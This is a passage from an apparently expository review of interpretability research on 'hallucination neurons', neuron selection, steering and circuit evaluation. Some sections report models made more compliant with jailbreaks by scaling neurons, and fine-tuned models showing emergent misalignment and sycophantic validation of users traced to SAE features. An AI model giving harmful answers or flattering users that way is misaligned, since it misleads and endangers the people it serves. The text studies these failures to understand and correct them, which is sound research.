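| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
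| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

H-Neurons did better than the random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the accuracy of H-Neurons was 43.1%, lower than that of the random neurons or guessing. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that H-Neurons did better across all models and settings.

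The invented-entity test may also be easier than it looks. Any confident answer to a question about an invented entity is wrong, so a classifier may only need to distinguish answers from refusals. This could explain how random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9%.

The random control shows that the selection method finds better predictors than chance does. It gives little evidence about whether the signal is confined to these neurons, because the control sets are so small. In Llama-3.1-8B, two neurons per 100,000 is about nine, and several hundred random neurons might predict hallucination just as well.

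### Scaling the neurons from 0 to 3

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor α between 0 and 3, where 1 leaves them unchanged. They suspected that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even at the cost of truth or safety. They therefore measured how often the model did each of the following:

- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about the colour of a cat's feathers
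- followed made-up information in the prompt
- abandoned a correct answer after the user expressed doubt
- complied with a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt.

Compliance generally rose with α. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range. But some models' compliance with false premises and harmful requests dipped at intermediate strengths, and Gemma-3-4B's tendency to give in to doubt first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes activations outside their normal range.

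Gao and colleagues describe no random control for this experiment, although they used one for detection. A general disturbance could also make a model less likely to refuse or object. None of the four benchmarks measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions. In the benchmark with made-up information, the model is instructed to answer from the text provided, so "compliance" is arguably correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply scaling these neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

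Finally, they applied the classifiers to the base versions of the six models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The classifiers still ranked hallucinated answers above correct ones more often than chance. The weights of the H-Neurons also changed relatively little during the later training. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons originate in pre-training. Both results are consistent with that conclusion, but many neurons that the L1 penalty excluded could also have been predictive since pre-training.

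### Two nearly identical neurons

If neurons 1 and 2 always have the same CETT value, and the classifier needs a total weight of 4 on that value, it can put all the weight on either neuron or split it between them.

| Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

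All three options make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty, so they score equally on the training objective. The L2 penalty, a common alternative, is smallest when the neurons share the weight.

In practice, two neurons are never quite identical. If neuron 2's values are 1% smaller, it needs a weight of 4.04 to match a weight of 4 on neuron 1, so the L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on neuron 1. A different sample of questions could reverse this. Either way, the classifier gives one neuron a weight of zero, even though both predict hallucination almost equally well. An analyst who reads the list of selected neurons as a list of causes will overlook the omitted neuron, and switching off the selected one may do little if the omitted one has the same effect on the model.

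### Five diagnostics

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) proposed five checks for this kind of problem. They repeated the selection on Gemma-3-4B and on MedGemma-4B, a medical model from the same family, using TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open.

The detection result replicated. In Gemma, four to nine neurons predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, where 0.5 is chance. MedGemma's results were slightly lower on all three datasets.

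Cavus and colleagues say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare different quantities. Their figures are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figures they quote are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. They also count a refusal as an incorrect answer, so their "hallucinated" group may include questions that the model declined to answer, which Gao and colleagues excluded.

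The next table gives their results for Gemma. For the first three checks, the datasets are in the order TriviaQA, BioASQ, NQ-Open. (The TriviaQA figures come from a second run, which selected ten neurons.)

| Check | Result that casts doubt on localisation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
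| Stability over five resampled training sets | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 rankings | Less than 50% of the selected neurons are also at the top of the L2 ranking | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Comparison with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold | Discussed below |
| Overlap between datasets and between models | Average overlap at or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets, 0.23 between models |

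Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For two sets of ten, 0.47 means they share about six. Two sets of ten drawn at random from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share six, so the classifier isn't choosing at random. But about four of the ten change when the training data is resampled, and an analyst who ran the procedure once couldn't tell which four would change.

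The correlation check is weaker evidence than the figure of 19 out of 22 suggests. A correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share only about half of their variation, so the unselected neuron may be a poor substitute. Retraining the classifier without the selected neurons would test this directly. If the AUROC stayed the same, other neurons would carry the same information. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have such a close correlate.

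In Gemma, four neurons were selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, but none on all three datasets. One of the four, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, was also selected in MedGemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it on its own, but warn that it may only represent a larger group of correlated neurons.

### Whether suppression reduces false answers

For their fourth check, Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0, 1 or 2 and measured accuracy on 500 questions, with five random seeds.

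| Model and dataset | Suppressed (α = 0) | Unchanged (α = 1) | Doubled (α = 2) | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma on TriviaQA | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma on BioASQ | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing these neurons made both models less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate if the neurons caused hallucinations. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with the selected neurons and by 1.4 with random ones, so the selection accounts for a difference of one point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones lowered it.

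Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their test, McNemar's test, compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one. It checks whether the number of questions that changed from right to wrong differs from the number that changed from wrong to right by more than chance would explain. A significant result means that suppression changed accuracy. To show that the selected neurons matter more than others, they would need to run the same test between suppressing the selected neurons and suppressing random ones.

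The p-values may also be too small. A change of 0.9 points on 500 questions is a net change of four or five questions. Even if five answers changed, all from right to wrong, the p-value would be 0.06, not the reported 0.026. The test presumably pooled the five seeds, which would overstate the evidence if the same questions appeared in more than one seed.

Over-compliance could explain why accuracy fell. If suppressing the neurons makes a model more likely to say it doesn't know, refusals will replace some correct guesses as well as some false answers, and the scoring counts every refusal as an error. Counting false answers and refusals separately would test this.

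Two other studies found no clear effect on factual accuracy. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) scaled H-Neurons in three models, using 200 questions from each of six subject areas. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

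Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, steered neurons in four models on four sets of medical questions. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant advantage over the controls after correction for multiple tests. Some test sets contained fewer than 50 hallucinations, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed there. The researchers also steered only one layer at a time, so the results leave open whether steering several layers at once would work.

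### A replication with random controls

The best support for the original scaling result is Nguyen's self-published replication on Gemma-3-4B, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*. The classifier selected 38 neurons and reached 76.5% accuracy on held-out questions, almost the same as Gao and colleagues' 76.9%. Turning the neurons up from normal to maximum strength raised compliance with made-up information by 4.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 6.1), according to the project page, *A broader thesis, built from three anchors, inside one Gemma case study*. Scaling random neurons had no such effect on this benchmark or on questions with false premises.

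This supplies the control missing from the original experiment, at least for one model and two benchmarks. But only about 14% of the answers ever changed. The neuron with the largest weight passed none of six checks of its importance, and it dropped out of the classifier when Nguyen loosened the L1 penalty, which also increased the number of neurons with positive weights from 38 to 219. A large weight can therefore reflect how the penalty divides credit between similar neurons.

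Nguyen also compared H-Neurons with SAE features. The two detected hallucination about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.843 for the neurons and 0.848 for the features. But steering the features had almost no effect at any strength. Two sets of units can therefore predict an error equally well even though steering only one set changes the model's behaviour.

One apparent effect came from the limit on answer length. Turning the neurons up seemed to increase harmful answers by 6.2 percentage points when answers were limited to 256 tokens, the limit Gao and colleagues also used for harmful requests. Nguyen read some of the answers and noticed that they stopped in the middle of a disclaimer. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase shrank to 3.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. At low strengths, the model often wrote a long disclaimer first, and the shorter limit cut off the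 harmful content that followed. At high strengths, the disclaimers were shorter, so more of the harmful content fell within the first 256 tokens.

Nguyen concluded that scaling made harmful answers worse rather than more frequent. Highly actionable ones rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. But the size of the effect depends on the scoring system. Harmful answers rose by 2.3 percentage points per unit of α when scored by one automated evaluator, and by 0.5 when scored by its successor, a rise that could be due to chance. The successor's scores did show an increase in answers that complied substantially with the request.

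A scoring error also made Gemma's compliance with made-up information appear to rise and then fall as strength increased. At high strengths, Gemma wrote its answer in words instead of giving a multiple-choice letter, and the scoring program counted this as non-compliance. After Nguyen matched the text to the options, compliance continued to rise.

This work has had no formal peer review. Nguyen says in the essay that the random controls prove the neurons form a specific circuit, but calls them a distributed detector on the project page. The second description better fits the jump from 38 to 219 neurons. Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to this replication or the other studies.

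### How widely the signal is spread

Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether the choice of neurons matters when the classifier can use more of them. They trained classifiers on single layers and varied the number of neurons. Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones in sets smaller than about 50, but random neurons matched them once the sets reached about 300. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC ranged from 0.763 to 0.859 across the four models, compared with 0.767 to 0.863 for the best classifiers.

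Their L1 classifier kept 3,046 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while Gao and colleagues' classifier kept about nine in the entire model. The questions and settings differed, but the gap makes it hard to treat either count as the number of neurons involved in hallucination.

How activity was measured also affected which neurons ranked highest. Vankadaru and colleagues compared CETT with a simpler activation value taken from the same layer. The two detected hallucination almost equally well, but their lists of the top 50 neurons had only one to four neurons in common.

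Some of the apparent spread may come from differences between the datasets. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got between 7% and 75% of the answers wrong depending on the dataset, so a classifier that only recognised the dataset would score fairly well on the combined data. A classifier using almost any few hundred neurons could probably distinguish an exam question from a question about a research paper. Within each of the two sets of exam questions, the PMC-LLaMA classifier's AUROC was only about 0.6, compared with 0.767 overall. The result is more convincing for Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier reached 0.86 and 0.79 within the same two sets. Comparing random and selected neurons within each dataset would show how much of the signal relates to hallucination.

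Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether a classifier trained on one subject works on another. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the other five subjects. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the tasks differed as well as the subjects. They included classifying the sentiment of financial news, judging whether actions are moral and finding vulnerabilities in code. A wrong sentiment label isn't a hallucination in the same sense as an invented fact. When Cavus and colleagues moved classifiers between three question-answering datasets, all six transfers scored above chance, but the results were uneven. The TriviaQA classifier scored 0.868 on BioASQ, while the BioASQ classifier scored only 0.626 on TriviaQA.

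### A more stable way to select neurons

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tried to make L1 selection less arbitrary. They looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict errors in five parts of an academic reference. Their classifier used an elastic net, which combines the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty so that similar neurons are more likely to share the weight. They trained it on 20 random subsamples of the data and kept only the neurons it selected in more than 60% of them. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed this threshold.

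The L2 penalty makes the classifier more likely to keep both of two identical neurons. With only an L1 penalty, it might alternate between them, so each would appear in about half of the subsamples and miss the 60% threshold. A stable neuron may still predict hallucination without causing it, so Chen and colleagues also set the neurons for each part of the reference to zero and measured how often the model got that part right.

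| Part of the reference | Unmodified model | Its own neurons off | Random neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI (the reference's permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

The gains for titles and authors are the most encouraging sign in these studies that switching off selected neurons can reduce false answers. But each condition included only about 100 requested references, so a six-point gain is about six references. Accuracy on years and venues fell. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones on four of the five parts of a reference, with a p-value of 0.062.

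The random control is also surprisingly harmful. Chen and colleagues selected at most 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons for any part, yet switching off the same number of random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points. In Transluce's experiment on decimals, switching off 500 random neurons in a much smaller model barely changed its accuracy. Until someone explains this drop, outperforming the random set is weak evidence for the selected neurons, and the comparison with the unmodified model is more informative.

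The neurons also affected parts of the reference that they weren't selected for. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it.

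## Tracing an error through a network, and testing whether the trace reproduces it

Circuit tracing follows an answer backwards through the network, from the output scores to the units that raised them, then to the earlier units that activated those, and finally to the tokens of the prompt. It is meant to show how neurons affect one another and lead to a particular answer, which a list of neurons that predict hallucination doesn't show. A trace can be tested by running the traced units without the rest of the network. If those units produce the model's answers, they should give the same answers on their own, including the wrong ones.

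### How a graph links units to an answer

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the explanation for one behaviour. Its nodes are units or larger components, such as attention heads, and its edges are the connections through which one node influences another. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram, usually for a single prompt, whose edge strengths come from attribution.

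Arora and colleagues weight an edge by how much of the answer's score passes along it. Suppose neuron T has an activation of 4 and contributes 2 to the score of "Austin", and attribution assigns 1 of T's 4 units of activation to an earlier neuron S. The edge from S to T then carries 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 of the score.

Many graphs use features from transcoders instead of neurons. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, again with only a few active features. An analyst can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace the answer through its features.

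Tracing is much easier through a linear network, so these methods replace the nonlinear parts with linear ones that match them on the prompt being studied. They also freeze attention, which means treating how much each head attends to each token as fixed (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, 2025). The graph can then show what information a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

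### A few hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by tracing how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

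The test replaces every unit outside the circuit with its average activation. It then measures faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty).

Each term is an average of the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's score, and "empty" means all the units are set to their average values. If the term is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4.6 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. A second measure, completeness, is measured with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. It should be near 0, because a high value would mean the remaining units can favor the right verb without the circuit.

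About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. (A neuron used at two token positions counts as two.) Circuits built from the MLP's internal activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from its output. SAE features still had a slight advantage when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients, but not when they used RelP, an attribution method that needs one backward pass instead of ten.

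So neurons can explain this behaviour as compactly as SAE features, without needing a second network. But the connections between neurons are less compact. Reaching a faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons, which is too many for a person to read.

The labels were also of limited help. One neuron in the agreement circuit is labeled "direct references to objects or concepts" for its negative activations, but the researchers found that these occur on plural subjects such as "they". Someone searching the labels for grammatical number would have missed this neuron.

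The researchers then traced 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with meaningful labels, which fell into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Because the researchers chose a strength between −4 and 4 for each group, it would be useful to compare these results with steering random groups at strengths chosen the same way.

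Steering one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. This is a recognisable mistake, but the researchers induced it. Testing whether the same neuron is responsible when the model makes that mistake without steering would require a collection of natural errors.

### Recognising a wrong step from its graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) started from natural errors. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems by chain of thought, writing out its working before the answer, and they labelled each step as right or wrong. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation on a wrong number counts as correct.

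They trained a transcoder for every MLP in the model and built an attribution graph at the last token of each step. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, including the number of active features, the strength of their activations, the density of their connections, and the model's confidence in its next token. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to distinguish the graphs of wrong steps from those of right ones. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best alternative on each task.

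| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC from graphs | AUROC of best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True/false logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 |

The alternatives included measures of the model's confidence and two classifiers trained on the model's average activations over a step. The classifiers did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56.

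Most of the classifier's alarms would be false, despite its high AUROC of 0.925, because errors are so rare. A threshold that catches 95% of the arithmetic errors would also flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, the classifier would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. The method is also far too slow for routine checking, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a research instrument.

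They conclude that errors leave a structural fingerprint on the graph, but structure played a smaller part in their results than that suggests. Removing the measures of how the graph is connected lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on how active and influential the individual nodes were lowered it to 0.883. Training the same classifier on transcoder activations alone would show how much the tracing adds.

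Part of the signal exists before the model makes the mistake, since graphs built at the last token before an arithmetic step gave an AUROC of 0.860. The classifier may be recognising difficult steps, much as a blur-detecting neuron tracks an image classifier's errors. Problem length can't fully explain the result, because the method kept its advantage among problems with the same number of operators. A stricter test would compare right and wrong steps that perform the same operation on similar numbers.

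A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best alternative, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.458 on true/false logic, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that, for answers based on retrieved documents, graphs of right answers are deep, dense and spread out, while those of wrong answers are shallow, sparse and centralised. The fingerprints transferred poorly between kinds of reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that this contrast holds for errors in general.

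Zhao and colleagues also repaired two errors. In the first, the model had to evaluate −(5+(4*9)). It reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 instead of negating it, and answered −42. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers suspected that a multiplication signal was missing. They amplified a transcoder feature associated with multiplication just before the step, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41. In the second, 7*((5+9)+7), the model multiplied by 7 too early. Setting one multiplication feature to zero made it finish the addition first and reach the correct answer, 147.

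The researchers take these repairs as evidence that the fingerprints play a causal role, but the repairs changed single features, not the density or depth of a graph. The classifier doesn't receive the features' identities, so the researchers had to find the multiplication feature by inspecting the graph. Amplifying such a feature would probably make the model more likely to multiply whether or not a weak signal had caused the error. They could check this by amplifying it on problems where subtraction is the right next step. If the model multiplied on those too, the repair would be weak evidence of what caused the original error.

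### Tracing misaligned answers to features

Some errors concern a model's behaviour rather than a number or a fact. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) studied two such cases at OpenAI. One model learned during fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Another sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

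OpenAI's earlier method compared a misbehaving model with a well-behaved one and selected the SAE features whose activity differed most. This requires two closely related models, and the features that differ most may not cause the behaviour. The new method needs only the misbehaving model. The researchers sampled several completions of the same prompt until they had a good one and a bad one. For each feature, they estimated its contribution to a completion at each token of the prompt:

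δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the layer's activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the completion's log-loss with respect to the activations. A lower loss means a more probable completion. They subtracted the good completion's δ from the bad one's, then averaged over tokens and pairs.

Suppose the activation along d is 2 above average, and the gradient along d is −0.3 for the bad completion and −0.1 for the good one. The two contributions are 0.6 and 0.2, so the feature's score is the difference, 0.4. This difference comes entirely from the gradient, because the model processes the prompt before it writes either completion and the activation is therefore the same in both calculations. The method can therefore find a feature that is equally active before good and bad answers, which comparing activity on those prompts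 could not do.

To test the method, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second. They steered each of the 100 features with the highest attribution scores and each of the 100 that the earlier method ranked highest, and GPT-5 graded the resulting text. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution than by the earlier method could reduce the bad behaviour in the misaligned model or produce it in a well-behaved one, and their average effect was larger. The researchers compare these effects with the typical range for random features, a control that many steering experiments lack. But the two rankings drew on different data, so the advantage may not come entirely from using gradients.

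The same feature ranked first in both cases. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature, and its associated words include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Strengthening it had a larger effect than strengthening any other feature they tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The feature can therefore produce both behaviours in a model that did not have them. This is weaker evidence that the feature produced those behaviours in the misaligned models, since a strong push toward extreme language could make many kinds of answer worse. Suppressing the feature in those models, at strengths within its normal range, is the more relevant test of that.

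### Whether a circuit makes the same mistakes

Faithfulness is an average, so a circuit can have perfect faithfulness without making any of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one is 3, 3, 3 and −1 on four questions, so it gets the last one wrong. A circuit with a difference of 2 on every question has the same average but answers all four correctly.

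*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had already warned that average faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, and found that one of the circuits failed on a significant fraction of its task. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) focused on the model's errors, comparing each circuit's error agreement with its correct agreement, the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.

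Error agreement is the percentage of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. If the model makes 100 errors, and the circuit gives the same wrong answer on 40, a different wrong answer on 25 and the right answer on 35, the circuit's error agreement is 40%.

In the main example, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here Sara. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

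They tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, which other researchers had mapped by hand, and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, keeping each removal only if the output barely changes. EAP-IG ranks connections by attribution, and Edge Pruning learns which to keep. All three are designed to match the full model's output probabilities and never use the correct answer, so their objectives don't favour right answers over wrong ones.

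When everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the four circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers. The table shows how many of its errors they reproduced, and the results when the replacement activations came from a similar sentence with three different names.

| Circuit | Size | Errors reproduced, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, similar sentence | Right answers reproduced, similar sentence |
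| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapped by hand | 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% | 91.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 11.8% | 24.8% | 91.5% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 41.7% | 51.4% | 97.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 or 268 edges | 11.4% | 17.6% | 93.7% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the errors. Under mean ablation, every circuit reproduced fewer than that, because it usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one. Edge Pruning's circuit had a faithfulness of 1.486, which means it preferred the right name by more, on average, than the full model did. The hand-mapped circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on almost 99% of all prompts, but neither figure shows that it failed to reproduce most of the errors.

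### Rare errors, narrow margins and shifted scores

One possible reason is that the automated methods had few errors to work with, since the model got only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits wrong. But the gap also appeared on a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Gemma-2-2B got 430 of the 1,119 examples used to find the circuits wrong. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the errors.

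In a follow-up on the name task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's circuit search. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because errors are so rare, the loss outweighs the gain. In 10,000 prompts with 88 errors, the new circuit would reproduce about 24 more errors but about 760 fewer right answers. Building the discovery set from 500 errors and 500 right answers had a similar effect, with an error agreement of 44.2% and a correct agreement of 91.4%.

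Circuits may also reproduce fewer errors than right answers because models tend to err on close decisions, which any small disturbance can reverse. To test this, the researchers compared errors with right answers that had almost the same margin. Margins hardly mattered on the name task, where the hand-mapped circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. They mattered a great deal for some models on the science questions. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers on the harder question set, but only 46.7% of those with margins as narrow as the errors'. That is less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced, so close decisions can explain the gap in this case.

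A circuit might also have the right mechanism but a slight bias in its output. Suppose it scores the right name 0.5 higher than the wrong one on a prompt that the model gets wrong. Adding 1 to the wrong name's score on every prompt would reproduce this error without explaining it. Zhang and colleagues used such shifts as a control. Taking replacement activations from prompts that the model got wrong improved error agreement, but a simple shift improved it at least as much. On science questions in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, adding a fitted constant to the score of each answer letter raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement also rose. An improvement in error agreement is evidence for a circuit only if it exceeds what a shift can achieve.

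The gap does not appear in every test. In a second task, a small model had to choose the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates, and it erred on 35% of the test prompts. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Guessing among the 13 wrong candidates would reproduce about 8% of the errors, so the circuit captures much of what goes wrong. But the result depends on the type of ablation. With replacement values fitted to match the model's output, the same circuit reproduced about 60% of the errors and 90% of the right answers.

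The gap can also narrow because a circuit has become worse. For the hand-mapped circuit on this task, changing the ablation reduced the gap from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Telling an improved circuit from a damaged one therefore requires both the gap and correct agreement.

### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing errors in the parts of the network that the hand-mapped circuit omits. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. They scored additions by the gain in error agreement, minus a small penalty for each addition and eight times any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. For example, an addition that raised error agreement by 20 points and lowered correct agreement by 1.5 would score 20 − 8 × (1.5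 − 0.5) = 12, before the small penalty.

The final circuit had 63 additions. The researchers fixed it before testing it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Right answers reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original with shifted scores | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| Original with 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Random sets of additions with a matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Adding more of the network therefore helps somewhat whichever parts are added, but the selected heads helped far more. They also raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% when the researchers took replacement activations from similar sentences.

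In total, the extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 right answers. In a further check on 5,200 fresh prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, which exceeded the limit of 0.5 that the researchers had set. At that rate, the extension would have lost about 220 right answers in the main test. It recovers errors that the original circuit misses, but the number of right answers it loses is less certain than the first result suggested.

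The researchers next traced how the additions produced the 137 errors. In the original circuit, attention heads called Name Movers copy a name into the answer, and S-Inhibition heads make them less likely to copy the repeated one. Where a head attends depends on how a query from its current position compares with a key from each earlier position. The added heads altered the signal from the S-Inhibition heads, and this changed the Name Movers' queries. Inserting only the altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

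When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the sentence's object, such as "bone", with information from "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. They repeated this while holding the S-Inhibition signal fixed, and 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object influences the choice of name partly through that signal, though it isn't clear which property of the word is responsible.

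A second route runs through the correct name. Five first-layer heads change how the network represents that name, which changes the name's keys and makes the name harder for the Name Movers to retrieve. Inserting only these changed keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

This evidence about natural errors is unusually detailed, and it includes interventions that both cause and correct them. But it covers only the 169 of the model's 225 errors that the extended circuit reproduces. The other 56 may have different causes.

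### What follows for tools that work on neurons

These circuits consist of attention heads and connections between large components, so the results don't measure how well any neuron-level tool explains errors. But the hand-mapped circuit kept every MLP active, so it included all of the model's neurons, and it still failed to reproduce most of the errors because some attention outputs were missing. A tool that ranks neurons could therefore miss the cause and pick out later neurons that only pass the error on.

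Freezing attention can also hide the cause of an error. In the name task, many errors arose because altered queries made the Name Movers attend to the wrong name. A graph with frozen attention could show that a head copied "Courtney" into the answer, but not why the head attended to "Courtney". Both RelP and the usual transcoder graphs have this limitation. Analysts who use them to trace an error should therefore also check whether attention differs between the failing prompt and a similar one that the model gets right.

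Arora and colleagues evaluated their agreement circuits by average scores, so we can't tell from them whether 200 neurons reproduce Llama's mistakes with verbs. To test this, an analyst could easily generate sentences on which the model chooses the wrong verb, ablate everything outside the circuit, and count how often the same wrong verb appears. Randomly chosen neurons and a simple shift toward singular or plural verbs would serve as controls.

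A short list such as the H-Neurons can't run as a circuit by itself, but an analyst could run a similar test by copying the neurons' activations from a failing run into a closely matched run that gives the right answer, then checking whether the same error appears. Sandoval did this with a whole attention layer, for one pair of numbers. The share of errors that reappear over many pairs would show how much of the problem the chosen neurons account for.

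High error agreement would still not prove that an explanation is right. The complete network reproduces all of its own errors, so error agreement means little unless the circuit's size is also reported. A circuit can also match the model on a particular input by coincidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence about whether two algorithms are similar.

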